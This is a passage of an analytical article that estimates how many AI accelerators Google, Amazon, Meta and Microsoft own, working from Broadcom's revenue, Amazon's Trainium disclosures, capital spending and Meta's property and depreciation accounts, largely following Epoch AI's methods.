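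### What Google pays Broadcom

Broadcom reports its AI semiconductor revenue every quarter, but that figure combines custom accelerators, which it calls XPUs, with networking products. Its executives have told investors that XPUs make up roughly 65–70% of the total. That share would be $8–8.5 billion of the $12.2 billion in AI revenue for fiscal 2024.

Broadcom's two main XPU customers that year were Google and Meta. Because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board, Meta disclosed spending about $987 million with Broadcom. Subtracting that leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google.

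In fiscal 2025, which ended on November 2, Broadcom's AI revenue was almost exactly $20 billion. At a 65% share, XPUs brought in about $13 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Google accounted for around 90% of this, or about $12 billion. Epoch AI gets $12–13 billion if it assumes that Google's TPU purchases grew as fast as its total capital spending, and other analysts' models give $11–13 billion. Epoch AI inferred the 90% partly from an HSBC forecast that Google's share would be 78% in 2026, as Broadcom's other customers expanded their own programs.

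### Building a price from the parts of a chip

To estimate the price of a TPU, Epoch AI first adds up what it costs Broadcom to have one made:

- **Logic die.** This is the silicon that does the calculations. Its cost depends on the price of a wafer, how many dies fit on it and how many of them work.
- **High-bandwidth memory.** The cost is the chip's memory capacity times a price per gigabyte.
- **Advanced packaging.** TSMC joins the die and the memory in one package.
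- **Other parts.** These include the circuit board, power delivery, assembly and testing.

As with Nvidia's B200, the price is the production cost divided by one minus the seller's gross margin. A TPUv7, which Google calls Ironwood, costs $4,600–5,500 to produce. At the middle of that range and a 60% margin, the price is $5,050 ÷ 0.40, or about $12,600. Epoch AI's median is slightly lower because Epoch AI uses a range of margins, from 50% to 65%. The computing power per chip in the table below comes from Epoch AI's sales data.

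| Chip | Production cost | Price to Google | Median price | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPUv5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 | 0.20 |
| TPUv5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 | 0.46 |
| TPUv6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 | 0.93 |
| TPUv7 | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 | 2.33 |

One semiconductor research firm gives almost the same prices for the three older chips, but only $8,000 for the TPUv7. Two other reports put the TPUv7 at $12,000 and $13,000.

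The evidence on Broadcom's margin on custom chips is indirect. In early 2024, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that these chips could earn margins similar to the company's overall margin, then about 75%. In 2025, Broadcom said they earned less than that, and UBS estimated 55%. In early 2026, Tan rejected a suggestion that the margin was only 45–50%.

For a given Broadcom revenue and production cost per chip, a higher Broadcom margin means fewer chips, because more of Google's payment is profit. The number of chips is proportional to one minus the margin, so an estimate of 2 million TPUs at a 60% margin becomes 2.5 million at 50% and 1.75 million at 65%.

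The cost of memory could cause a larger error. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that Broadcom doesn't supply memory to its customers. If the excluded memory includes the high-bandwidth memory inside the TPU, Epoch AI's price is too high. A TPUv7 has 192 gigabytes of this memory, which costs about $2,900 at $15 per gigabyte, more than half of the production cost. Without it, the price at a 60% margin would be about $5,400, and the same revenue would correspond to more than twice as many chips. But Broadcom may have meant only the ordinary memory in servers, and the reported prices of $12,000–13,000 are consistent with a chip that includes its memory.

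### Two million TPUs or three?

Epoch AI estimates that Google took delivery of roughly 2 million TPUs a year in 2024 and 2025. Purchases of $12–13 billion in 2025 work out to $6,000–6,500 per chip, well above the price of the TPUv6e, the main model that year.

Two million TPUs looks low for a full year of purchases in 2025, based on the quarterly figures that Epoch AI published in January 2026. Those figures add up to 2.2 million TPUs in 2024 and 2.35 million between January and November 2, 2025. About 87% of the 2025 chips were TPUv6es, so the average price was only about $4,400. At that price, $12–13 billion would buy 2.7–3.0 million chips. TPUv7s would have had to make up about a quarter of the year's chips to raise the average to $6,250, the price at which that money buys two million, but TPUv7 production began only in the second half of 2025.

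The table shows what $12.5 billion would buy with different mixes of chips at Epoch AI's median prices.

| Chips bought | Average price | Units | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| All TPUv6e | $4,100 | 3.0 million | 2.8 million H100e |
| Three-quarters TPUv6e, one-quarter TPUv7 | $6,075 | 2.1 million | 2.6 million H100e |
| All TPUv7 | $12,000 | 1.0 million | 2.4 million H100e |
| All TPUv5p | $6,000 | 2.1 million | 1.0 million H100e |

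Confusing the two newest models, the TPUv6e and the TPUv7, changes the estimated number of chips a lot but the estimated computing power only a little, because the TPUv7 costs about three times as much and is 2.5 times as fast. Confusing an older model with a newer one can change the computing power much more than the number of chips. For example, the second and fourth rows have the same number of chips, but one has more than twice the computing power.

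Epoch AI revised its TPU estimates in January 2026, after experts advised it that Google switches production from one TPU model to the next faster than it had assumed. It moved the start of TPUv6e production back to the third quarter of 2024 but assumed it was the dominant TPU by early 2025. It also slightly lowered its range for Broadcom's margin. According to Epoch AI's changelog, the revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% but their computing power by 36%.

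Google and Broadcom publish little about the mix of TPU models, so Epoch AI relies on product announcements and conversations with experts. Its estimate for the TPUv6e in the third quarter of 2025 has a wide range, from 560,000 to 920,000 units.

### Amazon's own figure for Trainium

The same method would not work well for Amazon's Trainium chips, because Amazon owns the chip designer Annapurna Labs and its outside design partners, Marvell and Alchip, earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from TPUs. Epoch AI instead starts from Amazon's statement, in its February 5, 2026 results, that it had "1.4 million chips landed" of Trainium2.

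"Landed" could mean delivered or already running. The figure seems to be for early February rather than the end of December. On the earnings call, executives said "over 1.4 million". Epoch AI uses 1.4 million for the end of 2025 and suggests a margin of error of about 10%.

Before Amazon released this figure, Epoch AI had estimated the total from data centers. Satellite images and company statements suggested that two sites in Project Rainier, which Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic, had about 714,000 and 320,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. To get from there to Amazon's whole fleet, Epoch AI needed two more shares:

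total Trainium2 = chips at the two sites ÷ (sites' share of Anthropic's chips × Anthropic's share of all chips)

It put the first share at 70–85% and the second at 60–90%. The middle values give 1.03 million ÷ (0.775 × 0.75), or about 1.8 million chips. Epoch AI's simulation gives a central estimate of 1.9 million and a range of 1.3–2.7 million. Epoch AI first published an estimate of 2.5 million in January 2026, almost 80% more than Amazon's figure, and cut it to 1.4 million in March.

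If Amazon's total and the estimates for the two sites are both right, the sites held about 74% of all Trainium2 chips, close to the 77% maximum that the two ranges allow. Either Amazon had fewer chips elsewhere than Epoch AI assumed, or the two sites held fewer than it estimated.

SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000. At that price, 1.4 million of them would cost $5.6 billion and provide about 930,000 H100e. The same computing power in H100s, at $25,000 each, would cost about $23 billion. Amazon's accounts therefore show far less spending for this capacity than an Nvidia buyer's would.

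Other Amazon chips are harder to count. Estimates for the older Trainium1 and Inferentia range from about 200,000 to 1 million in 2024, but each chip has around 30% of a Trainium2's computing power. Even 1 million of them would make up at most about 20% of the computing power of Amazon's own chips. Trainium3 became generally available in December 2025. Epoch AI left it out because the only volume figure it found was a February 2025 forecast of about 180,000 chips that year. This omission will matter more as Amazon installs more Trainium3 chips.

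### Meta's chips

Meta develops its own accelerator, MTIA, with Broadcom. In March 2026 it said it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of these chips. Epoch AI thinks most were the older MTIA 100 and 200, which have a small fraction of an H100's computing power, and leaves MTIA out of its totals. If Meta had 300,000 chips with a tenth of an H100's power each, they would add only 30,000 H100e.

The omission matters more from 2026 because Meta has begun deploying the newer MTIA 300 and Broadcom is selling more custom chips to companies other than Google. Broadcom's AI revenue was $16.7 billion in the quarter to August 2, 2026, according to Xinhua's *Broadcom Q3 revenue jumps 86 pct on strong AI demand* (2026). Millward reports that XPUs made up 73% of it, or about $12.2 billion. If HSBC's forecast of a 78% share for Google is right, other customers spent about $2.7 billion that quarter, roughly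 twice as much as in all of fiscal 2025. The figure does not show how much Meta bought, because it includes OpenAI's first accelerator, Jalapeno, which Broadcom had just started shipping. Epoch AI also leaves out Microsoft's Maia chips, about which little information is public.

### When other companies buy TPUs

Until the end of 2025, Epoch AI could assign every TPU to Google. But in late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic placed orders worth $21 billion for TPUv7s directly with Broadcom. Dividing $21 billion by the $12,000 chip price gives 1.75 million chips, which is almost certainly far too many.

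Epoch AI counts them from their power use instead. Tan described Broadcom's 2026 deliveries to Anthropic as 1 gigawatt of computing. A TPUv7 is rated at 960 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.7 to cover the other equipment in the servers and network:

1,000,000,000 watts ÷ (960 watts × 1.7) ≈ 613,000 chips

Epoch AI rounds this to 600,000. The count would be above 1 million if the gigawatt included only the chips' own power, and below 600,000 if it included cooling and the rest of the building.

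If the $21 billion pays for 600,000 chips, each costs $35,000, nearly three times the price of the chip alone, probably because Anthropic is buying complete racks. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* puts the first 400,000 chips at about $10 billion in finished racks, or $25,000 each. At that price, $21 billion would buy 840,000 chips. Broadcom's revenue from racks also makes the usual TPU model overcount chips, because the model divides revenue by the price of a chip alone.

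In October 2025, Anthropic announced plans to use up to 1 million TPUs. The Next Web reports that it will rent 600,000 of these from Google Cloud, so those should be counted in Google's fleet and only the other 400,000 in Anthropic's.

By late 2026, Broadcom had said that Anthropic's chips were arriving but not how many it had delivered. In March, Tan said the company was "off to a very good start" on the 1-gigawatt deployment. Epoch AI took this to mean that deliveries might have begun in January, and set a loose upper limit of 250 megawatts, or about 150,000 chips, for the first quarter of deliveries. On a call in September, Broadcom's finance chief said that the deployment was underway and that the first $35 billion of financing had closed in June. Tan warned on the same call that memory shortages and unfinished buildings could delay the use of chips that Broadcom had shipped.

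Google itself now sells TPUs. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google supplies TPU systems to customers' own data centers and has agreements with Oracle and the infrastructure company Crux AI. Google called these sales "a meaningful contributor" to its cloud growth in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI also plans to buy TPUs, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

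Converting Google's TPU revenue into a chip count would require a different price per chip than converting Broadcom's, because a TPU system includes networking and software. Morgan Stanley expects Google to sell 0.3 gigawatts of systems in the second half of 2026 and 3.2 gigawatts in 2027, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. The bank values the 2027 sales at $84 billion, or more than $40,000 per chip at Epoch AI's conversion rate.

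These sales could take a large part of Google's supply. The 3.2 gigawatts would power about 2 million chips if newer TPUs used as much power as the TPUv7. Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* gives a production forecast of 5 million TPUs for 2027. On those figures, about 40% of that year's TPUs would go to other owners. Epoch AI expects Anthropic to own 10–20% of 2026 production.

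### New TPUs and new suppliers

The TPU model assumes that Google buys all of its TPUs from Broadcom, which may no longer be true. Google has split its eighth generation into the TPU 8t for training models and the TPU 8i for running them. daily.dev reports that Broadcom designed the 8t, that Taiwan's MediaTek designed the 8i, and that both are due in late 2027. But Tan said in September 2026 that Broadcom had already begun production shipments of the 8i.

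Tan's statement is the stronger evidence because he was describing his own company's shipments. It shows that Broadcom is still a supplier, but does not rule out a role for MediaTek. If MediaTek also supplies TPUs, a count based only on Broadcom's revenue will miss the ones from MediaTek.

If Google accounted for 78% of Broadcom's XPU revenue in the quarter to August 2026, as HSBC forecast for the year, its share would be about $9.5 billion, enough for some 790,000 chips at the TPUv7's price. This count is rough because the model now needs many assumptions. Part of Broadcom's revenue may have come from Anthropic's racks, some of the chips were TPU 8is, whose price is unknown, and HSBC made its forecast before the year was over.

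The TPU 8i Max has two chips in one package and twice the computing power of the 8i, according to *Google's AI chip business nears 100 customers* (Rijo, 2026). Analysts will need to check whether a figure for this model refers to chips or packages, as they did with Nvidia's Blackwell.

### The largest fleet

Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. Epoch's January 2026 data add up to about 5.7 million TPUs delivered between late 2022 and early November 2025, with a combined computing power of 3.1 million H100e. About 70% of that computing power arrived in 2025.

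Google also owns Nvidia chips. Epoch AI says the AI developer xAI had about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and that each of the four largest hyperscalers had four to seven times as much Nvidia computing power. Each of the four therefore had between 2.2 million and 3.9 million H100e from Nvidia. Google was one of the smaller buyers, so its Nvidia chips probably provided close to 2.2 million. Adding its TPUs brings the total to about 5.3 million H100e, nearly 60% of it from TPUs.

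Microsoft, the largest Nvidia customer, would have about 3.9 million H100e from Nvidia and perhaps 300,000 from AMD. If Epoch AI's TPU estimate were 25% too high, Google would still have about 4.7 million H100e, but its lead over Microsoft would be about half as large. Epoch AI cautions that the conversion to H100e is most accurate for model training.

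## How many chips does a company's capital spending buy?

Analysts who start from Nvidia's or Broadcom's revenue have to work out who bought the chips. Capex avoids that problem because each buyer reports its own, but it also pays for land, buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers. To get from capex to chips, analysts remove this other spending and divide what remains by a price:

chips = capex × share spent on servers × share of server spending on accelerator systems ÷ price per installed accelerator

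An accelerator system is a complete server or rack, with its accelerators, ordinary processors, memory and internal connections. The price per installed accelerator is the system's price divided by the number of accelerators in it. A company's spending on these systems in a given period, divided by the price per installed accelerator, gives the number of accelerators it bought from all suppliers in that period.

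Capex is the only one of the four inputs that every hyperscaler publishes, but its definition varies. Meta (2026) reported $72.2 billion for 2025, made up of $69.7 billion in purchases and $2.5 billion in principal payments on finance leases. Leaving out the lease payments would lower a chip estimate by less than 4%. The definition matters more for Microsoft. In the quarter to September 2026, its total capex was $45.2 billion but its cash payments were $39.4 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). An estimate based on the cash figure would be 13% lower. Finance leases and equipment that Microsoft has received but not yet paid for can both cause such a gap.

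### The share spent on servers

Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, regularly tells investors how the company divides its spending on technical infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reports that Ashkenazi put the split for the last quarter of 2025 at about 60% for servers and 40% for data centers and networking equipment. Converge Digest gives the same split for the previous quarter, and S&P Global (2026) gives it for the $195–205 billion that Alphabet plans to spend in 2026. The split has stayed about the same while Alphabet's yearly spending has roughly doubled.

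The 60% on these calls measures something different from the 60% in Alphabet's property note, reproduced by edgar.tools (2026). The note counts networking equipment with servers, while Ashkenazi counts it with data centers. The note also covers everything Alphabet still owns, including buildings that outlast several generations of servers, so servers make up a smaller share of the balance than of each year's spending.

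Microsoft groups its capital spending by how long the assets last. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of the $45.2 billion in spending went to short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs (ordinary processors). That share is probably an upper limit for servers, since short-lived assets can also include networking equipment.

Oracle spends an even larger share on equipment because it leases its data centers. Epoch AI quotes Oracle's statement that the "vast majority" of its capex goes to equipment that earns revenue, while leases cover land, buildings and power. A dollar of Oracle's capex therefore buys more chips than a dollar of Meta's. Oracle's capex was about $35 billion in the year to November 2025, roughly half of Meta's in 2025. If 90% of Oracle's capex and 60% of Meta's went to servers, Oracle spent 73% as much on servers as Meta did.

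Epoch AI would have put Oracle's share of Nvidia's data center revenue at about 6% based on total capex alone, but raised it to 7–8% because of Oracle's leases and rapid growth. This adjustment is cautious, since 73% of Meta's 13% share would be 9.5%. But Oracle has said AI accounts for only part of its cloud growth, so some of its equipment must be ordinary servers.

Meta doesn't publish a split, but its property note gives rough limits. During 2025, the balance for servers and network assets grew by $29.6 billion, or 41% of capex. Construction in progress grew by another $23.7 billion. If all of that was servers waiting to be installed, the share would be 74%. Both shares would be higher if they included spending to replace retired servers. Among assets already in service, servers and network equipment accounted for 65% of the growth. A range of 50–70% for servers alone is reasonable, with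 Alphabet's 60% in the middle.

Meta's share could rise if it rents more of its buildings and spends less on constructing them. At the end of March 2026, it had $182.9 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data center space, according to its SEC filing (2026).

### The share of servers with accelerators

None of the hyperscalers reports how much of its server spending goes to accelerator systems. One way to estimate it is to assume that ordinary spending has stayed at its level before the AI boom and that all growth since then is due to AI. Epoch AI finds that Oracle's capex has grown about fivefold since before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and that the other hyperscalers' capex has grown three- to fourfold. Under this assumption, AI now accounts for 67–75% of capex at those other companies. If the same share applies to server spending, about 70% of it goes to accelerator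 systems.

This method can underestimate AI's share of capex if AI spending has displaced ordinary spending. In early 2024, the technology blog Platformonomics used a similar method for Microsoft, whose capex had been steady at 13–14% of revenue before rising by about four percentage points. Attributing the increase to AI gave an estimate of about $9 billion in AI spending for 2023, or 22% of Microsoft's capex. But Nvidia's customer disclosures suggested that Microsoft had spent $11.58 billion with Nvidia alone. Platformonomics concluded that Microsoft's ordinary cloud spending had fallen relative to its revenue.

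That conclusion assumes that Microsoft was the unnamed customer that accounted for 19% of Nvidia's revenue, but the customer could have been a server manufacturer. More recently, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* counted $68 billion of additions to Microsoft's physical assets as AI-related purchases, which also suggests a high share. The example below uses shares of 60%, 70% and 80%.

### Meta's spending in 2025

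The last input is the price of a complete system per accelerator. For Nvidia's GB200 racks, the estimates discussed earlier range from $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU, and Epoch AI puts the typical cost below $50,000, including networking. Hopper servers, which Meta could still buy in early 2025, cost less per GPU, while GB300 racks cost more. A middle value of $45,000 allows for a mix of these systems.

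The price and the server share must cover the same equipment. Alphabet's 60% leaves out networking equipment, so the price should leave out the cables and switches that connect one rack to another. An analyst who starts from Meta's growth in "servers and network assets" needs a higher price that includes them.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | $72.2bn | $72.2bn | $72.2bn |
| Share spent on servers | 50% | 60% | 70% |
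| Server spending | $36.1bn | $43.3bn | $50.6bn |
| Share of that on accelerator systems | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Accelerator system spending | $21.7bn | $30.3bn | $40.4bn |
| Price per installed accelerator | $50,000 | $45,000 | $36,000 |
| Accelerators bought | 430,000 | 670,000 | 1.12 million |

The highest estimate is 2.6 times the lowest, although each input varies by much less. The outer columns assume all three inputs are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the range narrows to about 520,000–910,000 chips.

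An estimate from Nvidia's revenue is similar. Meta's 13% share of Nvidia's data center revenue was worth about $25 billion in the year to January 2026. Subtracting networking and software, dividing by an average price of about $38,000 per GPU, and applying the bulk-discount correction gives about 560,000 GPUs. The middle estimate from capex is 20% higher, but it also includes AMD's chips and Meta's own MTIA accelerators. Both estimates include some chips that had not yet been installed at the end of the year.

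Dividing Meta's entire capex of $72.2 billion by the price of a chip would give three times the middle estimate. Jensen Huang put the price of a B200 sold separately at $30,000–40,000, and at $35,000 each, Meta's capex would buy about 2.1 million chips. Most of the error comes from counting spending on buildings and ordinary servers as spending on accelerators, which multiplies the count by 2.4. Using the price of a chip instead of a complete system multiplies it by another 1.3.

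The blog Platformonomics avoided the larger of these errors when it estimated Microsoft's H100 purchases. It divided only Microsoft's estimated payments to Nvidia, $11.58 billion, by about $30,000 per chip, which gave 385,000 H100s. Dividing all of Microsoft's 2023 capex, about $41 billion, by the same price would have given nearly 1.4 million. The blog noted that Microsoft probably got a discount, which would raise the count, and that some of the money went to networking, which would lower it. Networking made up about 18% of Nvidia's data center business at the time, and removing that share would cut the count to about 316,000.

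### Why the 2025 ratio fails in 2026

Meta now expects capex of $135–145 billion for 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). The midpoint is almost twice its 2025 spending. The middle estimate for 2025 works out to about $107,000 of capex per accelerator. If that ratio held, $140 billion would buy about 1.3 million accelerators.

In April 2026, Meta (2026) raised its capital spending forecast for the year by $10 billion, from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion. It attributed the increase mainly to higher component prices, and to a lesser extent to data center costs for capacity in later years. Neither adds accelerators in 2026, so dividing the extra $10 billion by $107,000 per accelerator would overcount them by about 93,000.

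Meta has not published what it pays per accelerator in 2026, so the table below uses three illustrative prices. The low price is the middle price from 2025. The middle price for 2026 is 16% higher, the same as the gap between Epoch AI's central prices for the GB200 and the GB300. The high price adds another 25% for more expensive memory and the first Rubin systems. The spending shares are the same as before.

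| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | $135bn | $140bn | $145bn |
| Accelerator system spending | $40.5bn | $58.8bn | $81.2bn |
| Price per installed accelerator | $65,000 | $52,000 | $45,000 |
| Accelerators bought | 620,000 | 1.13 million | 1.80 million |

With the middle shares and the $52,000 price, the old ratio gives 16% too many chips. At $65,000, Meta would get about 900,000 chips for $140 billion, and the old ratio would give 44% too many.

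The timing of purchases adds to the uncertainty. Meta spent $50.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and Gerut reports another $34.9 billion in the third quarter. To meet its forecast, Meta must spend $49–59 billion in the last quarter, more than a third of the year's total. If prices keep rising, much of the year's equipment will cost more than the average price from earlier quarters. Alphabet also needs to spend heavily in the fourth quarter, $63–73 billion after $51.4 billion in the third, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*.

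Updating the price alone does not fully correct the estimate, because more expensive servers also take up a larger share of capex. If s is the old share spent on servers and server prices rise by a factor p, a company that buys exactly the same equipment and buildings as before has a new server share of:

new share = s × p ÷ (s × p + 1 − s)

Suppose a company spends $60 billion on servers and $40 billion on everything else. If server prices then rise by 25% and the company makes the same purchases again, the servers cost $75 billion, total capex is $115 billion, and the server share is 65%. An analyst who used the old ratio of capex to chips would report 15% more chips than the company bought, and one who updated the price but kept the 60% share would report 8% fewer.

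Part of Microsoft's three-quarters share may reflect higher prices rather than more servers, since its spending on short-lived assets included higher memory and storage costs. If 60–70% of the money went to accelerator systems at $52,000 per chip, Microsoft bought about 390,000–460,000 accelerators in the quarter to September 2026. Nvidia's hyperscale revenue for the quarter to October implies about 390,000 GPUs if Microsoft still accounted for 35% of it. 凤凰网 reports that Microsoft spent less than planned in the September quarter because some computing capacity from other companies arrived late.

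When a price rises because the chip is better, a dollar can still buy more computing power. Epoch AI's central price for a GB200 is 32% higher than its 2024 price for an H100, but Epoch counts each Blackwell chip as roughly 2.5 H100e, so the chip cost per H100e fell from $28,200 to about $14,900. An analyst who uses an old ratio of dollars to H100e will therefore underestimate computing power after a change of generation and overestimate it after a rise in memory prices.

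### Epoch AI's two checks

Epoch AI used capital spending to test its estimates of how much Meta and Microsoft buy from Nvidia. These two companies suit the test because Nvidia supplies most of their AI computing power.

The first check divides each company's estimated spending on Nvidia products by its total capex. Epoch AI found that this ratio grew quickly through 2023 and reached 30% in 2024, as expected if AI was taking up a growing share of the companies' budgets. The figures below repeat the calculation with annual totals. They use Nvidia's fiscal years, which end a month after the calendar year.

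| Company and year | Assumed share of Nvidia's data center revenue | Implied spending | Capex | Nvidia's part of capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | 11% | $12.7bn | $39.2bn | 32% |
| Meta, 2025 | 11% | $21.3bn | $72.2bn | 30% |
| Meta, 2025 | 13% | $25.2bn | $72.2bn | 35% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | 21% | $40.7bn | About $110bn | 37% |

If Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue had stayed at 11%, the fraction of Meta's capex spent on Nvidia products would have fallen in 2025. Epoch AI considered this unlikely while AI was driving Meta's spending, which is partly why it raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%. The resulting estimates of Microsoft, Meta and Oracle's spending on Nvidia products are also in a ratio of roughly 3:2:1, in line with their capex.

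The case for raising the estimated share of Meta's capex that goes to Nvidia is plausible but not strong. Meta's construction in progress almost doubled during 2025, and some of that was probably unfinished data centers. A company that puts up buildings before filling them with chips can spend more on AI while Nvidia's share of its capex falls for a year.

For the second check, Epoch AI built a direct model that estimates Nvidia spending from total capex, much as the formula above does. It put Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 data center revenue at about 11% and Microsoft's at about 18%, both roughly 15% below the 13% and 21% that Epoch AI uses in its chip estimates. Epoch AI considers the model consistent with analysts' estimates but calls it only a sketch. For Meta, the two checks conflict, since the first led Epoch AI to raise the share from 11% and the second gives 11% again.

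A delay between Nvidia's sales and the hyperscalers' capex could explain the gap. Nvidia's data center revenue was $193.7 billion in the four quarters to January 2026 and $167.0 billion in the four quarters to October 2025. If chips appear in a hyperscaler's capex one quarter after Nvidia records the sale, capex for 2025 corresponds to the smaller total. True shares of 13% and 21% would then look like 11% and 18%. This explanation requires the delay to have stayed about the same all year. Epoch AI estimates that at CoreWeave, a neocloud, the time from Nvidia's sale to a working GPU fell from a quarter to about five weeks during 2025. A similar change at Meta and Microsoft would remove the effect.

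Nvidia's later revenue breakdown suggests that the 13% and 21% shares may also be slightly too high, which would explain part of the gap.

### Google's TPUs and Amazon's warehouses

Google's capex pays for both Nvidia GPUs and TPUs, which have very different prices. If Alphabet spends $200 billion in 2026, with 60% going to servers and 70% of that to accelerator systems, it will spend $84 billion on those systems. That would buy 1.6 million Nvidia GPUs at $52,000 each, or 3.4 million TPUs at $25,000 each, the reported per-chip price of Anthropic's first TPU racks. Google may pay less than Anthropic, which would raise the TPU count. The actual total depends on the mix of GPUs and TPUs, which capex alone does not show.

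Capex is also a poor guide to how much Google buys from Nvidia. Epoch AI puts Google's 2025 capex at about $90 billion, compared with Meta's $72 billion. Google spent $12–13 billion on TPU chips, and Epoch AI thinks its total TPU-related spending, including the equipment and buildings around the chips, was several times higher. If the total was three times as high, Google had about $53 billion left for everything else, which is less than Meta's entire capex. Google could therefore have bought less from Nvidia than Meta did, but its capex does not show how much less.

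Google also rents GPUs from other companies, and the rent does not appear in its capex. SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026) reports a deal with SpaceX worth $920 million a month, or about $11 billion a year.

Amazon has the largest capex of the five hyperscalers, but Epoch AI says that a large minority of it goes to retail infrastructure such as warehouses. Excluding spending like this can change a chip estimate substantially. Platformonomics found that Nvidia's data center revenue in the last quarter of 2023 equaled 49% of the combined capex of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It guessed that about 40% of that capex went to things other than data centers, including Amazon's logistics network. Counting only data center spending raised the figure from 49% to 81%.

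After subtracting warehouse spending, an analyst must still divide Amazon's data center spending between Nvidia GPUs and Trainium chips. At SemiAnalysis's estimate of $4,000 each, $1 billion buys 250,000 Trainium2 chips, or about 166,000 H100e. At Epoch AI's central price, $1 billion buys about 27,000 GB200s, or 67,000 H100e. Shifting a few billion dollars between the two could change an estimate of Amazon's purchases by hundreds of thousands of chips without changing its capex.

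## What do the property and depreciation notes add?

Capital spending (capex) is the money a company spends on assets during a quarter or a year. To estimate from capex how many accelerators a company owns, an analyst must add up several years of purchases and subtract whatever the company has retired. The property note reports the original cost of the assets a company holds on a single date. Meta's capex was $72.2 billion in 2025. At the end of that year, it had servers and network equipment in service that had cost $98.0 billion, some of it several years old.

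Meta is convenient to analyze because it lists servers separately from buildings. Its quarterly accounts also give the depreciation on servers and network equipment alone. An analyst can use these figures to estimate how much equipment went into service during a year, how long Meta expects it to last and roughly how old it is.

### Additions and retirements

The balance at the end of a year follows from the balance at the start:

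closing gross balance = opening gross balance + additions − retirements

The server line in Meta's property note grew from $68.4 billion to $98.0 billion during 2025, so additions exceeded retirements by $29.6 billion. Analysts call this calculation a roll-forward. Meta publishes neither additions nor retirements, and capex cannot substitute for additions because much of it went on buildings and on equipment not yet installed.

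Accumulated depreciation, the total charged so far on everything the company still owns, gives an estimate of retirements. It rises with each year's charge and falls when the company removes old equipment from its books:

depreciation removed with retired assets = opening accumulated depreciation + year's depreciation − closing accumulated depreciation

The quarterly depreciation charges for 2025 in Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* add up to about $18.3 billion. Meta's accumulated depreciation rose by only $14.0 billion that year, from $43.3 billion to $57.3 billion, so retirements removed about $4.3 billion.

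Buildings last much longer than servers, so most of what Meta retired was probably servers and network equipment. If it was all fully depreciated servers and network equipment, it originally cost $4.3 billion, and Meta put about $33.9 billion of new equipment into service. That second estimate rises to $35.0 billion if Meta had depreciated only 80% of the retired equipment's cost, or falls to $31.8 billion if half of the retirements were other kinds of property.

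Converting $33.9 billion into chips requires the same two assumptions as the capex method. If 70% went on accelerator systems, at $50,000 per accelerator including networking, about 475,000 accelerators entered service in 2025. The middle estimate from capex was higher, at 670,000, which makes sense because capex also includes accelerators that a company has bought but not yet installed. The 475,000 figure may be slightly too low, since some of the equipment that entered service early in the year was probably cheaper Hopper servers from 2024.

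The roll-forward for all of Meta's property also counts equipment that is missing from the cash figures. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows that gross property grew by $22.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Adding back about $1.5 billion of retirements and another $1.5 billion of assets that Meta moved to a different part of the balance sheet gives additions of about $25.5 billion, compared with cash purchases of only $19.0 billion. Most of the difference is probably equipment Meta had received but not yet paid for. Its unpaid bills for property were $16.0 billion at the end of March, up from $9.3 billion a year earlier.

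Meta reclassified some assets, mostly unfinished construction and land, as held for sale because it plans to contribute them to a third party and develop data centers with it. An analyst who saw only the balances in the roll-forward might wrongly conclude that Meta had retired equipment.

A write-down can also lower the recorded value of chips that are still running. Rajgopal explains that American rules require a company to write equipment down to fair value if the cash it expects from using and selling the equipment falls below book value.

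### Depreciation as a sign of chips at work

Because depreciation starts only when equipment is ready for use, a rise in the charge is a sign that new equipment has entered service. Meta assumes a life of 5.5 years, or 22 quarters, for most servers and network equipment. Under the straight-line method, a $40,000 accelerator therefore adds $1,818 to each quarter's depreciation. Analysts can run this calculation in reverse:

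equipment entering service ≈ increase in quarterly depreciation × useful life in quarters

Meta's depreciation on servers and network equipment rose from $2.63 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $4.38 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Multiplying the $1.75 billion increase by 22 gives $38.5 billion of new equipment, or about 540,000 accelerators on the assumptions above.

This is 14% more than the $33.9 billion from the roll-forward. The periods differ slightly because the depreciation figure includes some equipment that entered service in early 2026. Apart from that, the depreciation method should give too low an estimate, since depreciation on some old equipment ended during the year and offset part of the increase. Shorter lives for some of the equipment, or faster depreciation of machines that Meta planned to retire early, would raise the estimate.

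Depreciation also lags new capacity, since an accelerator that enters service on March 1 adds only one month of depreciation to the first quarter. Meta's total depreciation rose by about $0.3 billion between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, which implies roughly $6 billion of new servers. The roll-forward gives about $9.5 billion for the same quarter. Meta's capex that quarter was $19.8 billion, and its construction in progress grew by $10.5 billion, so much of the new spending had not yet produced working capacity.

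### The life implied by the accounts

A company's balances and charges also give an average life for its equipment:

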